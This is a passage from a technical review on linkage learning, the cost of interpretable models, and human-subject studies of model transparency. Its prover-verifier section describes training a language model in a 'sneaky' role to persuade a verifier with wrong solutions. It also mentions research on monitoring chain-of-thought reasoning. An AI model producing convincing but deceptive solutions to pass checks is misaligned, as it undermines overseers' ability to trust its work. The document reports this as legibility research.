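$$\begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } u = 5 \\ 4 - u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best string is 11111, but the average scores for smaller groups of bits favor 00000. If the other four bits are random, a bit set to 0 gives an average score of 2 and a bit set to 1 gives 1.375. With the fifth bit random, setting four bits to 0 gives an average of 3.5 and setting them to 1 gives 2.5. Ones score higher only when all five bits are considered together.

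Researchers join several traps into one long string and add up their scores. Ten five-bit traps make 50 bits, or about $10^{15}$ candidates. An optimizer that knew which bits formed each trap could try the 32 settings of each trap separately, 320 in all. *iBOA* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2008) tested an algorithm that ignores links between bits and records only how often each bit is 1 in good candidates. The algorithm failed on strings of 20 bits or more, even with extremely large populations.

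### Modeling the good candidates

The Bayesian Optimization Algorithm, or BOA, starts with random candidates and keeps the better ones. It fits a probability model to them, draws new candidates from the model, and repeats. The model is a Bayesian network. This has arrows like a causal graph, but here an arrow means only that one bit helps to predict another among the good candidates. BOA adds arrows one at a time, as GES does when it starts building a causal graph. The finished network gives each string the probability

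$$p(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(X_i \mid \Pi_i)$$

where $\Pi_i$ stands for the bits with arrows into $X_i$.

Suppose selection keeps every setting of a single trap that scores at least 3. Seven settings survive: 11111, 00000, and the five strings with a single 1. Each bit is 1 in two of the seven. A model that treats the bits as independent would therefore produce 11111 about once in 525 draws, while a network that connects all five bits can produce it once in seven, its share of the survivors.

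Some problems have blocks within blocks. In one 27-bit example, each solved group of three bits acts as a single bit in a larger group, and the same happens one level up. The dissertation *Bayesian Optimization Algorithm* introduces hierarchical BOA, or hBOA, for problems like this. hBOA stores the probabilities more compactly. It also preserves different kinds of candidates, because a partial solution that looks inferior at one level may be necessary at the next.

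Finding the best Bayesian network is NP-hard. Emmendorfer and Pozo (2007) note in *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* that even an approximate search can become a bottleneck when the algorithm repeats it every generation. Many later methods therefore measure only pairs of variables.

### Trees and dependency matrices

The common measure for a pair is mutual information, which is zero if the two variables are independent:

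$$I(X, Y) = \sum_{x, y} p(x, y) \ln \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The values for all pairs form a dependency matrix. *Multi-Objective Parameter-less Population Pyramid for Solving Industrial Process Planning Problems* (Przewozniczek, Dziurzanski and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn this matrix into a linkage tree, using an example with five candidates: 0101, 0101, 1111, 1101 and 0011. Positions 2 and 3 depend on each other most strongly, so the algorithm joins them first, then adds position 1. It adds position 4 last, although that position is 1 in every candidate and the data therefore cannot show whether it depends on the others.

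An algorithm called LTGA introduced this use of linkage trees, and GOMEA developed it further. For each group in the tree, GOMEA copies the values at those positions from one candidate into another. It keeps the change unless the score falls. If one candidate has solved a trap and the tree contains the right group, the others can copy all five bits in one step.

*Optimization by Pairwise Linkage Detection, Incremental Linkage Set, and Restricted / Back Mixing* (Hsu and Yu, 2015) introduced DSMGA-II, which builds its groups from the same kind of matrix. It starts with a random variable and repeatedly adds the variable that depends most, on average, on those already in the group, giving a series such as {3}, {3, 1}, {3, 1, 5}. The algorithm flips the bits of each group in turn, smallest first, until the score improves. It then tries the successful pattern in every other candidate.

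### Testing variables directly

Empirical linkage learning changes variables and observes the score instead of counting patterns in a population. For example, the test that Tinós and colleagues use links two variables if flipping one changes how flipping the other affects the score.

This test can easily miss the links in a trap. At 00000, flipping the first bit lowers the score by 1. With the second bit already set to 1, flipping the first still lowers the score by 1, so the test finds no link. At 00111, flipping the first bit lowers the score from 1 to 0, but with the second bit set to 1 it raises the score from 0 to 5. The test detects the link between two bits only when the other three are all 1, which is one of their eight possible settings, and a search drifting toward zeros may seldom reach that setting.

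Testing every pair separately would take many extra evaluations. Tinós and colleagues avoid this by building the test into an ordinary local search. After a flip improves the score, the search tries the same variables again in the same order and compares each effect with the one it recorded earlier.

Differential grouping applies a similar test to continuous variables. It shifts one variable by a set amount, repeats the shift after moving a second variable, and links the two if the effects on the objective differ by more than a small tolerance. The tolerance allows for rounding errors, but a poorly chosen one can hide weak links or create false ones.

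These tests detect something slightly broader than linkage. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1, and the score is $x + y + xy$. Changing $y$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 if $x$ is 0 and 2 if $x$ is 1, so the test links them, even though the best value of $y$ is 1 in both cases. The flipping test is guaranteed never to report a false link, but only in the sense that the effects of any two variables it links do not simply add up.

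Bayesian optimization, a different method from BOA despite its name, can also learn this kind of structure. It uses a statistical model of the score to choose each new candidate, which suits problems that allow few evaluations. With many variables, the model is easier to fit if the score is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few of them. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups* (2018) allows those groups to share variables. On artificial functions, knowing the true groups greatly improved the search. When the algorithm had to learn them, it did poorly at first because it had too little data. It overtook a version without overlapping groups around when its learned graph of which variables belong together came closer to the true one.

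### How much faster the search becomes

On traps, learning which variables are linked greatly slows the growth in the number of evaluations as the problem gets larger. Pelikan and colleagues tested BOA and iBOA, a version that keeps no population and updates its model from small contests between new candidates. With five-bit traps, the number of evaluations grew roughly as $n^{2.04}$ for BOA and $n^{1.43}$ for iBOA, where $n$ is the length of the string. The theoretical prediction was $n^{1.55}$. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the number of evaluations by about four for BOA and by less than three for iBOA, even though it squares the number of possible strings. With four-bit traps, the number of evaluations grew as about $n^{1.69}$ for both.

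These figures leave out the runs used for tuning. The researchers first looked for the smallest population size, or the equivalent setting in iBOA, that succeeded in ten runs out of ten. Someone with a new problem would not know this number in advance.

Emmendorfer and Pozo give more direct evidence that the structure itself matters. Their algorithm keeps only single-variable frequencies, but it sorts similar candidates into clusters and tries to preserve the most informative parts of each cluster when it combines them. When they turned this step off or made it random, the algorithm could not find the best solution to any of their test problems. In *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms on the One-Dimensional Spin Glass with Power-Law Interactions*, Pelikan and Katzgraber (2009) also found that hBOA outperformed two genetic algorithms that combine candidates in fixed ways. They used a physics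 problem involving magnets that affect one another at a distance.

The learned model can also replace some evaluations. Pelikan and Sastry (2004), in *Fitness Inheritance in the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*, extended BOA's network to store average scores as well as probabilities. It estimates a new candidate's score as

$$f_{est} = \bar{f} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \bar{f}(X_i \mid \Pi_i) - \bar{f}(\Pi_i) \right)$$

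which is the overall average plus a correction for each bit, given the bits it depends on. On four- and five-bit traps and a simple problem without links, this could reduce the number of real evaluations by a factor of 30 or more. It helped even when the algorithm evaluated fewer than 1% of candidates. Traps have exactly the kind of structure that such a network can represent, however, so the savings on a less regular problem could be much smaller.

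Some evidence also comes from industry, where Przewozniczek and colleagues studied production planning in factories that make bulk goods. Their linkage-learning method found better plans than two standard methods that do not learn links. It was only slightly better than a version of GOMEA, but considerably faster. They also cite research showing that such methods lose their advantage when they learn poor links.

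*Parameterless Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) objects that real problems are rarely complete black boxes. If people can read the links between variables in the evaluator's code, learning them by trial and error wastes effort.

### A theory of when decomposition works

Yu, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Working Principles of Model-Based Genetic Algorithms in PAC Framework*, treat finding the blocks as a learning problem. Their definition of linkage depends only on the problem, not on any algorithm. When some variables are fixed, the rest are set to their best values. A set of variables $S$ is linked to another variable $v$ if, for each member of $S$, there is some way of fixing $S$ such that freeing that member would change the best value of $v$. In a trap, fixing a single bit at 0 changes the best value of every other bit from 1 to 0.

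With this definition, they prove that any problem with a bounded degree of linkage can be split into parts. They also prove that the best solutions to nearly separable problems of bounded difficulty are "probably approximately correct" learnable, meaning that an algorithm can get close to the right answer with high probability from a reasonable number of samples. Under further conditions, they show that an algorithm can find the decomposition in polynomial time. The theory assumes a single best solution. It is also hard to know whether a new problem meets the conditions, because checking the definition directly means solving the optimization problem with some variables fixed.

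Yu and colleagues give an example of a link between bits that an algorithm would almost never notice. The score of a 100-bit string is its number of ones, except that the string of all zeros scores 1.5. If the other 99 bits are all 0, a bit should also be 0, because 1.5 beats 1; otherwise it should be 1. They argue that such links barely affect the search because they come up so rarely. That is reasonable if the goal is only to find the best string, but someone checking a design for dangerous combinations may care most about an interaction that appears in one rare setting, and the search is unlikely to find it.

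### Missed and false links

An optimizer that quickly solves long strings of traps has probably found most of the important links. Pelikan and colleagues argue this for iBOA because an optimizer whose model missed those links could not solve longer strings in a reasonable time. But speed is much weaker evidence about whether the model also contains false links.

Lima (2009), in *Substructural Local Search in Discrete Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, compared BOA's networks with the true structure of ten five-bit traps. Each trap has ten pairs of bits, which makes 100 true links in total. In a typical run with the K2 scoring rule, the networks had at most 20 false links, and the final network had about 90% of the true ones. With another rule, BIC, a network in the middle of the run had about 350 false links. Both runs solved the problem, although more than three-quarters of the links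 in that BIC network were wrong even if it contained all 100 true ones.

False links do little harm here because BOA also learns how strongly each variable affects the others. In one of Lima's examples, the network correctly linked bit 2 to the other four bits in its trap, but also to bit 29, which belongs to a different trap. Bit 29 made a difference for only about 5% of candidates, changing the chance that bit 2 was 1 from about 42% to 54%. BOA therefore generated new candidates almost as if the link were absent. A diagram without the probabilities would show this link in the same way as the correct ones.

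Much of the error came from how BOA selected candidates. In tournament selection, small groups of candidates compete and the winners become the data for the model. The best candidates win several times, so their accidental features are repeated too and look like patterns. The networks were much more accurate when Lima used a single copy of each top candidate. A larger penalty for extra links also helped, even with tournaments. Hauschild, Pelikan and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Models in Hierarchical BOA*, found that hBOA's networks closely matched the structure of their test problems. Lima points out that this study used single copies and that its result does not carry over to tournaments.

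More accurate networks do not always speed up the search much. Lima describes an experiment in which other researchers used an exact method to find the best network. The method was practical only for problems of up to 20 variables. The networks matched the problem more closely, but the search was only marginally faster.

False links do more harm when the optimizer also uses the network for other purposes. Lima added a local search to BOA that used the network to choose groups of bits to improve together. This made BOA faster, but the advantage shrank on strings longer than about 140 bits, because larger problems had more false links, which made the groups too big.

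GOMEA is partly protected from mistaken links because it tests every change. If it copies a group of variables that do not belong together, the score will often fall and GOMEA will undo the change, wasting one evaluation. Przewozniczek and colleagues note that even random links sometimes improve a search. A successful design therefore does not prove that every link in the accompanying linkage map is real.

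### Overlapping blocks and conflicting structures

Blocks in practical problems often share variables. Hsu and Yu give an example with 12 bits arranged in a circle and three five-bit traps, each sharing one bit with each neighbor. With the trap scores used above, the string of all zeros scores 12. Solving one trap gives 111110000000, which scores only 11, because the shared bits lower the scores of the other two traps by 1 each. Solving two traps only brings the score back to 12. The best string, all ones, scores 15.

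A single linkage tree cannot represent all three traps. Any two groups in a tree are either separate or one inside the other, so a tree with a group for bits 1 to 5 cannot also have one for bits 5 to 9. DSMGA-II avoids this by building a new series of groups from each starting variable. Hsu and Yu found that it needed fewer evaluations than hBOA and a version of GOMEA on this and five other kinds of problem. Przewozniczek and colleagues report that the Parameter-less Population Pyramid, which keeps many different linkage trees, does better than LTGA and DSMGA-II on overlapping problems.

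Bayesian networks can represent overlapping blocks, but this flexibility makes false links more likely. Lima explains that a model that puts each variable in exactly one group can put a variable in the wrong group only by removing it from its true one, which usually makes the fit worse. A Bayesian network can add a false link and keep all the true ones.

A problem can also have different links in different regions. Guijt, Alderliesten and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Multi-Structured Problems by Introducing Linkage Kernels into GOMEA*, give the example of two variables that are strongly related in opposite ways in two groups of good candidates. In the simplest case, they are always equal in one group and always different in the other:

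| Candidates | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Group B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In either group, one variable completely determines the other. When the groups are combined, the mutual information between the two variables is zero and the link disappears. This can happen, for example, when a design is meant to be both cheap and fast, and the choices that matter together for cost differ from those that matter together for speed.

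Guijt and colleagues learn a separate tree for each candidate from the candidates most similar to it, its neighbors. The number of neighbors is the square root of the population size, so a population of 400 uses 20 for each tree. The algorithm copies values only from those neighbors. On two kinds of test problem with several structures, it performed far better than GOMEA with a single tree or DSMGA-II. But a person who wants to understand the problem has 400 trees to compare, and averaging them could hide the differences that made the method work.

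### Showing the links to users

A correct map can still be useless to a reader. In the knapsack problem, the aim is to choose the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Any two items can interact through the limit, so a complete map would link every item to every other. Tinós and colleagues therefore give each link a strength, which they define as the average difference that flipping one variable makes to the effect of flipping the other:

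$$v(h,g) = \frac{1}{2^N} \sum_{x} \omega_{g,h}(x)$$

Here $\omega_{g,h}(x)$ is that difference for candidate $x$, and the sum covers all $2^N$ candidates. For two bits in the same five-bit trap, the difference is 6 in one-eighth of candidates and 0 in the rest, so the strength is 0.75. Their algorithm has to estimate the strength from the candidates it visits, and it averages only the nonzero differences, so it would report 6 for these two bits. A link that matters for only a few candidates can therefore get as high an estimate as one that matters for all of them.

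Tinós and colleagues also drew these weighted maps for feature selection, which means choosing which columns of data a prediction model should use. They suggest that the maps can help people see how features interact. Each link describes how two features together affect the evaluator's score, which mostly measures accuracy. Two features might be linked because they are useful in combination, or because they contain the same information, so the second adds little to the first.

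Some links may also depend on the examples used for testing. One dataset contains 208 sonar recordings, about 62 of which were used for testing. Changing a single prediction therefore moves the accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, which can be enough to create a link. Such a link meets the method's definition, but it might disappear with a different set of recordings.

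## What do explicit outputs cost in performance and computing?

Linkage learning often makes up for the computing it uses, because the optimizer uses the links it finds to search faster. A readable program, formula or decision tree may not help the search at all, and producing one can make the search harder, which takes more computing. Symbolic regression, for example, is NP-hard. The result can also perform worse, because the optimizer can choose only among readable candidates. People also have to choose the language or features that those candidates use.

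The performance cost has a precise definition. Let $F$ be the set of all candidates, $R$ the readable ones among them, and $L(f)$ the average loss of candidate $f$ on new inputs. The cost is

$$\min_{f \in R} L(f) - \min_{f \in F} L(f)$$

The performance gap between the best candidate in $F$ and the best readable one cannot be negative, because every readable candidate also belongs to $F$. In practice, though, researchers can compare only the candidates their optimizers found. The measured gap is too large if the search missed a good readable candidate. It can fall below zero if the opaque candidate did well in training but badly on new inputs.

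### Why simple models often do as well on tabular data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin advises building readable models in the first place. This often sacrifices little accuracy, at least for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*.

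Their explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le \min_{g \in F} L(g) + \epsilon\}$$

The name comes from a Japanese film that shows four different views of the same murder.

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, where models are close if they make nearly the same predictions. If four balls of radius $\delta$ centered on complicated models fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models, one in each ball.

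Random outcomes tend to make the set larger. Of two people with identical credit histories, one may repay a loan and the other may not, and no model can predict both outcomes from the histories alone. This noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models overfit more easily. Analysts respond by allowing only simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

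Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, on who defaults on a loan. FICO released the data for a competition to explain opaque models, whose organizers thought that accurate readable models did not exist. Boosted trees (a combination of many decision trees) were right 72.3% of the time and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. A single decision tree with seven leaves, or final outcomes, reached about 72%, and an optimizer found it in 8.1 seconds. A model that adds up a separate score for each of 11 features reached 72.4% and took about three seconds to find. These differences are smaller than the variation between test samples, about two percentage points for the network and the boosted trees. Rudin and colleagues cite similar findings for other tabular data, including work on rule lists (if-then rules that a person applies in order).

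Some of the performance loss once seen with explicit outputs came from weak search methods. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that Breiman, a statistician, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction in 2001. He was judging trees built by CART, a program that used rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree as a whole. Newer optimizers do that search, using more computing to recover accuracy that trees had seemed unable to provide. They can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

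Finding the whole Rashomon set takes much more computing than finding one good model, but it often still takes only minutes. A program called TreeFARMS can list every good small decision tree for a dataset, so users can choose one that fits their knowledge or a fairness requirement.

Having so many good models also makes it risky to draw conclusions about the world from any one of them. In the FICO data, one feature measures how much of their available credit people are using. Scrambling it raised the loss of a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, by 23%, but did not change the loss of a readable two-layer model that was about equally accurate. Someone could read both models correctly and reach opposite conclusions about whether the feature matters.

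Readable models can also improve performance by helping people find mistakes. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from very noisy records, some about equipment from the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could discuss the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the task. Rudin says this made the predictions more accurate. This is one researcher's recollection, without figures, but it describes a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset would not show.

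### Images, language and long tasks

Neural networks are far ahead on images and language, and Rudin attributes this to a lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complicated model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. The next word in a sentence is often uncertain, yet large networks predict it much better than any small readable model. Sorting a list involves no noise, and a short program does it perfectly. These cases depend on the argument's other condition, that a simple model exists close to the good complicated ones. Sorting meets that condition, but nobody has found such a model for recognizing objects in photographs or writing an essay.

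The same is true of long tasks, such as building a large piece of software. An AI agent may return code that people can read, but nobody can replace the agent itself with a readable program that does the job as well. Replacing the most capable AI with a fully readable system would therefore greatly reduce performance, at least with current methods.

### Programs that choose actions

In reinforcement learning, an optimizer looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward. The policy is usually a neural network but can also be a program. A method called VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a network that already performs well, for example at the video game Pong. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* that such trees, unlike programs with loops, cannot represent repeated behavior on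 their own.

Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) produced programs that drive a car in a racing simulator. Its optimizer, NDPS, also learns from a neural network. NDPS tries many short programs built from standard feedback controllers, which push a quantity such as engine speed toward a target. It tunes the programs' constants to match the network's actions, picks the program that earns the most reward, and then improves it.

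Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, compared the published lap times with those of new networks that they trained to drive more cautiously:

| Track | Program | Original networks | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
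| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

On the training tracks, the programs took 13% and 45% longer than the original networks. On tracks they had not seen, the programs finished and the networks crashed, which earlier researchers took as evidence that programs generalize better. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs were safer only because they drove more slowly. The original reward was

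$$\beta V \cos\theta - |V \sin\theta| - V|d|$$

with $\beta = 1$, where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the center. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 made speed along the track less valuable compared with staying in the middle.

Of the 13 cautious networks that learned to complete G-Track-1, 76% also finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. All four that learned Aalborg finished both of the other tracks. This supports the suspicion about speed, but the cautious networks were hard to train. Most of the 45 networks, 30 trained on G-Track-1 and 15 on Aalborg, never completed a lap.

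Trivedi and colleagues' system, LEAPS, writes programs with loops and conditions for a simulated robot on a grid. Its designers first generated 50,000 random programs and used most of them to train a network that represents each program as a point in a continuous space, with similarly behaving programs close together. For each new task, LEAPS searches this space for a point whose program earns a high reward. Training the network requires a lot of extra computing at the start, but LEAPS can reuse the network for other tasks.

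LEAPS learned its programs on small grids, but they still got the maximum score of 1 for climbing stairs and escaping a maze on grids of 100 by 100 cells. A network that received the whole grid as input scored 0 on both tasks. However, the programs could sense only the cells around the robot. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view, plus the robot's last action, it scored 1 on four of the five large-grid tasks. LEAPS scored 0.21 and 0.45 on two of those four. On the fifth task, harvesting, the network scored 0.04 and LEAPS scored 0.

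A robot that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. Much of the programs' advantage therefore came from the designers' choice of what the robot could sense. Making that choice is part of the design work, and a network can benefit from it too. Fewer inputs were not enough by themselves, though, because a more complex network with memory and the limited view also did badly.

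A test of leaving a tight parking space gave less clear results. The networks succeeded in 86% of attempts in training but only 18% when the space was tighter. The success rate of state-machine programs, which switch between a few fixed actions, fell from 26% to 16%. Neither kind of policy was reliable, although two of the 30 programs solved all 100 tighter cases and none of the 15 networks did.

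Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalize better on tasks that require an algorithm with organized memory. They designed a maze with few walls to follow and used FunSearch to write a policy for it. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a standard method that explores all nearby cells before more distant ones and works on a map of any size. A network with memory scored about 0.1 even on small maps. The comparison favored the program, because breadth-first search assumes the robot can jump between distant cells. It also relied on a single run, and the language model had probably seen the algorithm in its training data.

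### Extracting a program from a trained network

Another way to limit the performance cost is to train an opaque model first and then turn it into a program. NDPS and VIPER do this by imitating a network's actions. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, look inside the network instead. Their system, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time:

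$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current input, $y_i$ is the output, and $h_i$ is the network's internal state, which carries information from one step to the next. MIPS works in four steps:

1. It looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the network's weights without reducing accuracy.
3. It checks whether the internal states form clusters that represent whole numbers or bits, and labels each cluster accordingly.
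4. It lists how each state and input lead to the next state and output, then uses symbolic regression to find short formulas for these lists.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters. Each cluster represented one combination of two bits, the answer's current digit and the carry. There are also four possible pairs of input digits, so the network's whole method fits in a table of 16 rows.

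Whole numbers can be harder to recognize because a network may stretch and shift them. If the states are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5. For bits, it tries every way of labeling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways with two bits, 40,320 with three and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ with four, so this step soon requires too much computation to be practical.

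MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of the same tasks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The comparison dates from January 2024, and later language models write much better code. MIPS learns without human-written code, so it could in principle extract a method that nobody has written down.

Michaud and colleagues kept only the 62 tasks that a network had learned perfectly. For 30 of them, MIPS could not turn the network into a correct program, even though the network passed every test. People had designed these tasks, and many have well-known short solutions, so the failures are better evidence of a weak extraction method than of an unavoidable loss of performance. Extraction from the networks behind current AI systems would be much harder, since few of their tasks reduce to a small table of states.

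### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

OpenAI tried to make a language model's reasoning easier to check while keeping its output in ordinary prose. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems. Training it only for correct answers made it accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. When people had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

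The alternative training used a second model, the verifier, whose initial training took roughly a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. On each problem, the prover took one of two roles. It earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on examples that included these deceptive solutions, and repeated the process for several rounds.

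By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before it. But the method improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as about 60% for the method and 80% for training for correctness alone. A verifier much smaller than the prover made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

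Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate of the loss in performance may be too high, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Training also required known correct answers, and the experiment covered only one set of fairly easy problems. A test of whether people noticed errors in deliberately misleading solutions had design flaws, so the evidence about those solutions is weaker.

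Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained for both jobs was right only 22.3% of the time. Separating the jobs nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, but it required running a second model on each solution. Kim and Lee suggest that the single model may also have done worse because it had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separation.

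The translator preserves the solver's answer but not necessarily its reasoning. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. Such a translation may help someone check the answer, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Rewarding structure as well as correct answers

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) tried to put a language model's reasoning into a program. They trained a small model to solve math problems in Prolog, a language in which programs state facts and rules and a separate engine derives the answer. When the reward focused on correct answers, the best setting reached 90% accuracy, but less than 2% of its programs passed a basic test of structure. The model reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the last step.

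Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more structured programs reach only 62% to 74% accuracy. But one of their settings reached 88%, and 91% of its programs passed the structure test. It combined rewards for structure with an instruction to review the reasoning before writing code. The 88% and the 90% both come from allowing up to 20 attempts per problem and stopping at the first that returned a number. With one attempt, the most accurate setting reached 85%, while the most accurate one with mostly structured programs reached 72%. The extra computing thus reduced the gap from 13 points to two. However, the structure test required only one arithmetic constraint and one rule besides the final one, so a program could pass while the model still did much of its reasoning outside the program.

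Two other studies measured this tradeoff across existing models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the beginnings of written reasoning from 12 open models and tested whether they could finish the problems. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weaker ones (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for usefulness and was among the most accurate, at 70%, so a capable model can still write reasoning that weaker models can use. However, its reasoning was long and repetitive, which takes more computing and could tire human readers.

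OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff, in which a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one but uses more computing and is slightly less capable.

### What each method gives up

| Method | What people give up | When the cost vanishes or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Small optimal trees and rule lists | Seconds or minutes of computing; much more to list every good tree | Noisy tabular data, especially if readers find errors in the data |
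| Symbolic regression | A harder search, with no guarantee of the best formula | The true formula is short and uses the allowed operations |
| Linkage learning | Extra computing to find the links | Variables form strong groups, so the search becomes faster overall |
| AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode | Often, performance on a single hard case | One rule works for many problem sizes |
| Programs that choose actions | Speed on familiar tasks; work to design the language | New tasks need a general algorithm |
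| Extraction with MIPS | Correct programs for 30 of 62 tasks that a network had learned | The network's states represent a few bits or whole numbers |
| Prover-verifier training | Half of the gain in accuracy | A separate model writes the explanation, for extra computing |
| Structured reasoning in Prolog | 13 points of accuracy with one attempt | Up to 20 attempts reduce the gap to two points |

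## Do people catch more errors when they can read the structure?

Giving up performance for a readable result makes most sense if readers catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. Experiments with human readers give less reason to expect this than researchers often assume, partly because a readable result can help people with one task but not another.

Suppose a bank employee uses a formula to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Simulating the model means working out in advance what the formula will predict for a new applicant. Appropriate reliance means following the predictions when they are better than the employee's own judgment and overriding them when they are worse. Finding faults means noticing that a particular prediction is wrong, or that the formula leaves out something important. An employee can simulate the formula perfectly without ever asking whether it suits the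 applicant.

### Pricing apartments with a clear or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results.

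In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups each had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and that either displayed its numbers or hid them. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

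Each person practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. People in the groups with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model alone, so following it would have improved their estimates.

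The last two apartments tested whether people could spot the model's errors. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People with a clear model stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people with a hidden one, even though the number that caused the error was on their screens. The other test case was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people with a clear model also estimated its price less accurately. The evidence from this apartment is weaker because the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. People with no model gave lower estimates for both apartments, so seeing the prediction seems to have pulled estimates upward.

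A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to typical US levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned about the model. The researchers could then calculate the "weight of advice",

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the revised estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has a weight of 0.5. This measure also showed no meaningful difference between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. However, people with clear models were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments.

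The fourth experiment suggests why. Some participants saw extra text pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Without the text, people with a clear model again corrected fewer of its mistakes, but the difference almost disappeared when the text was shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who were busy with the model's numbers overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model, who had the most to read, were the worst at simulating it and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it fits the explanation.

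Both remedies take little effort. People can form their own judgment first, or software can flag unusual cases. But flagging only helps if someone already knows what kind of case is likely to cause trouble.

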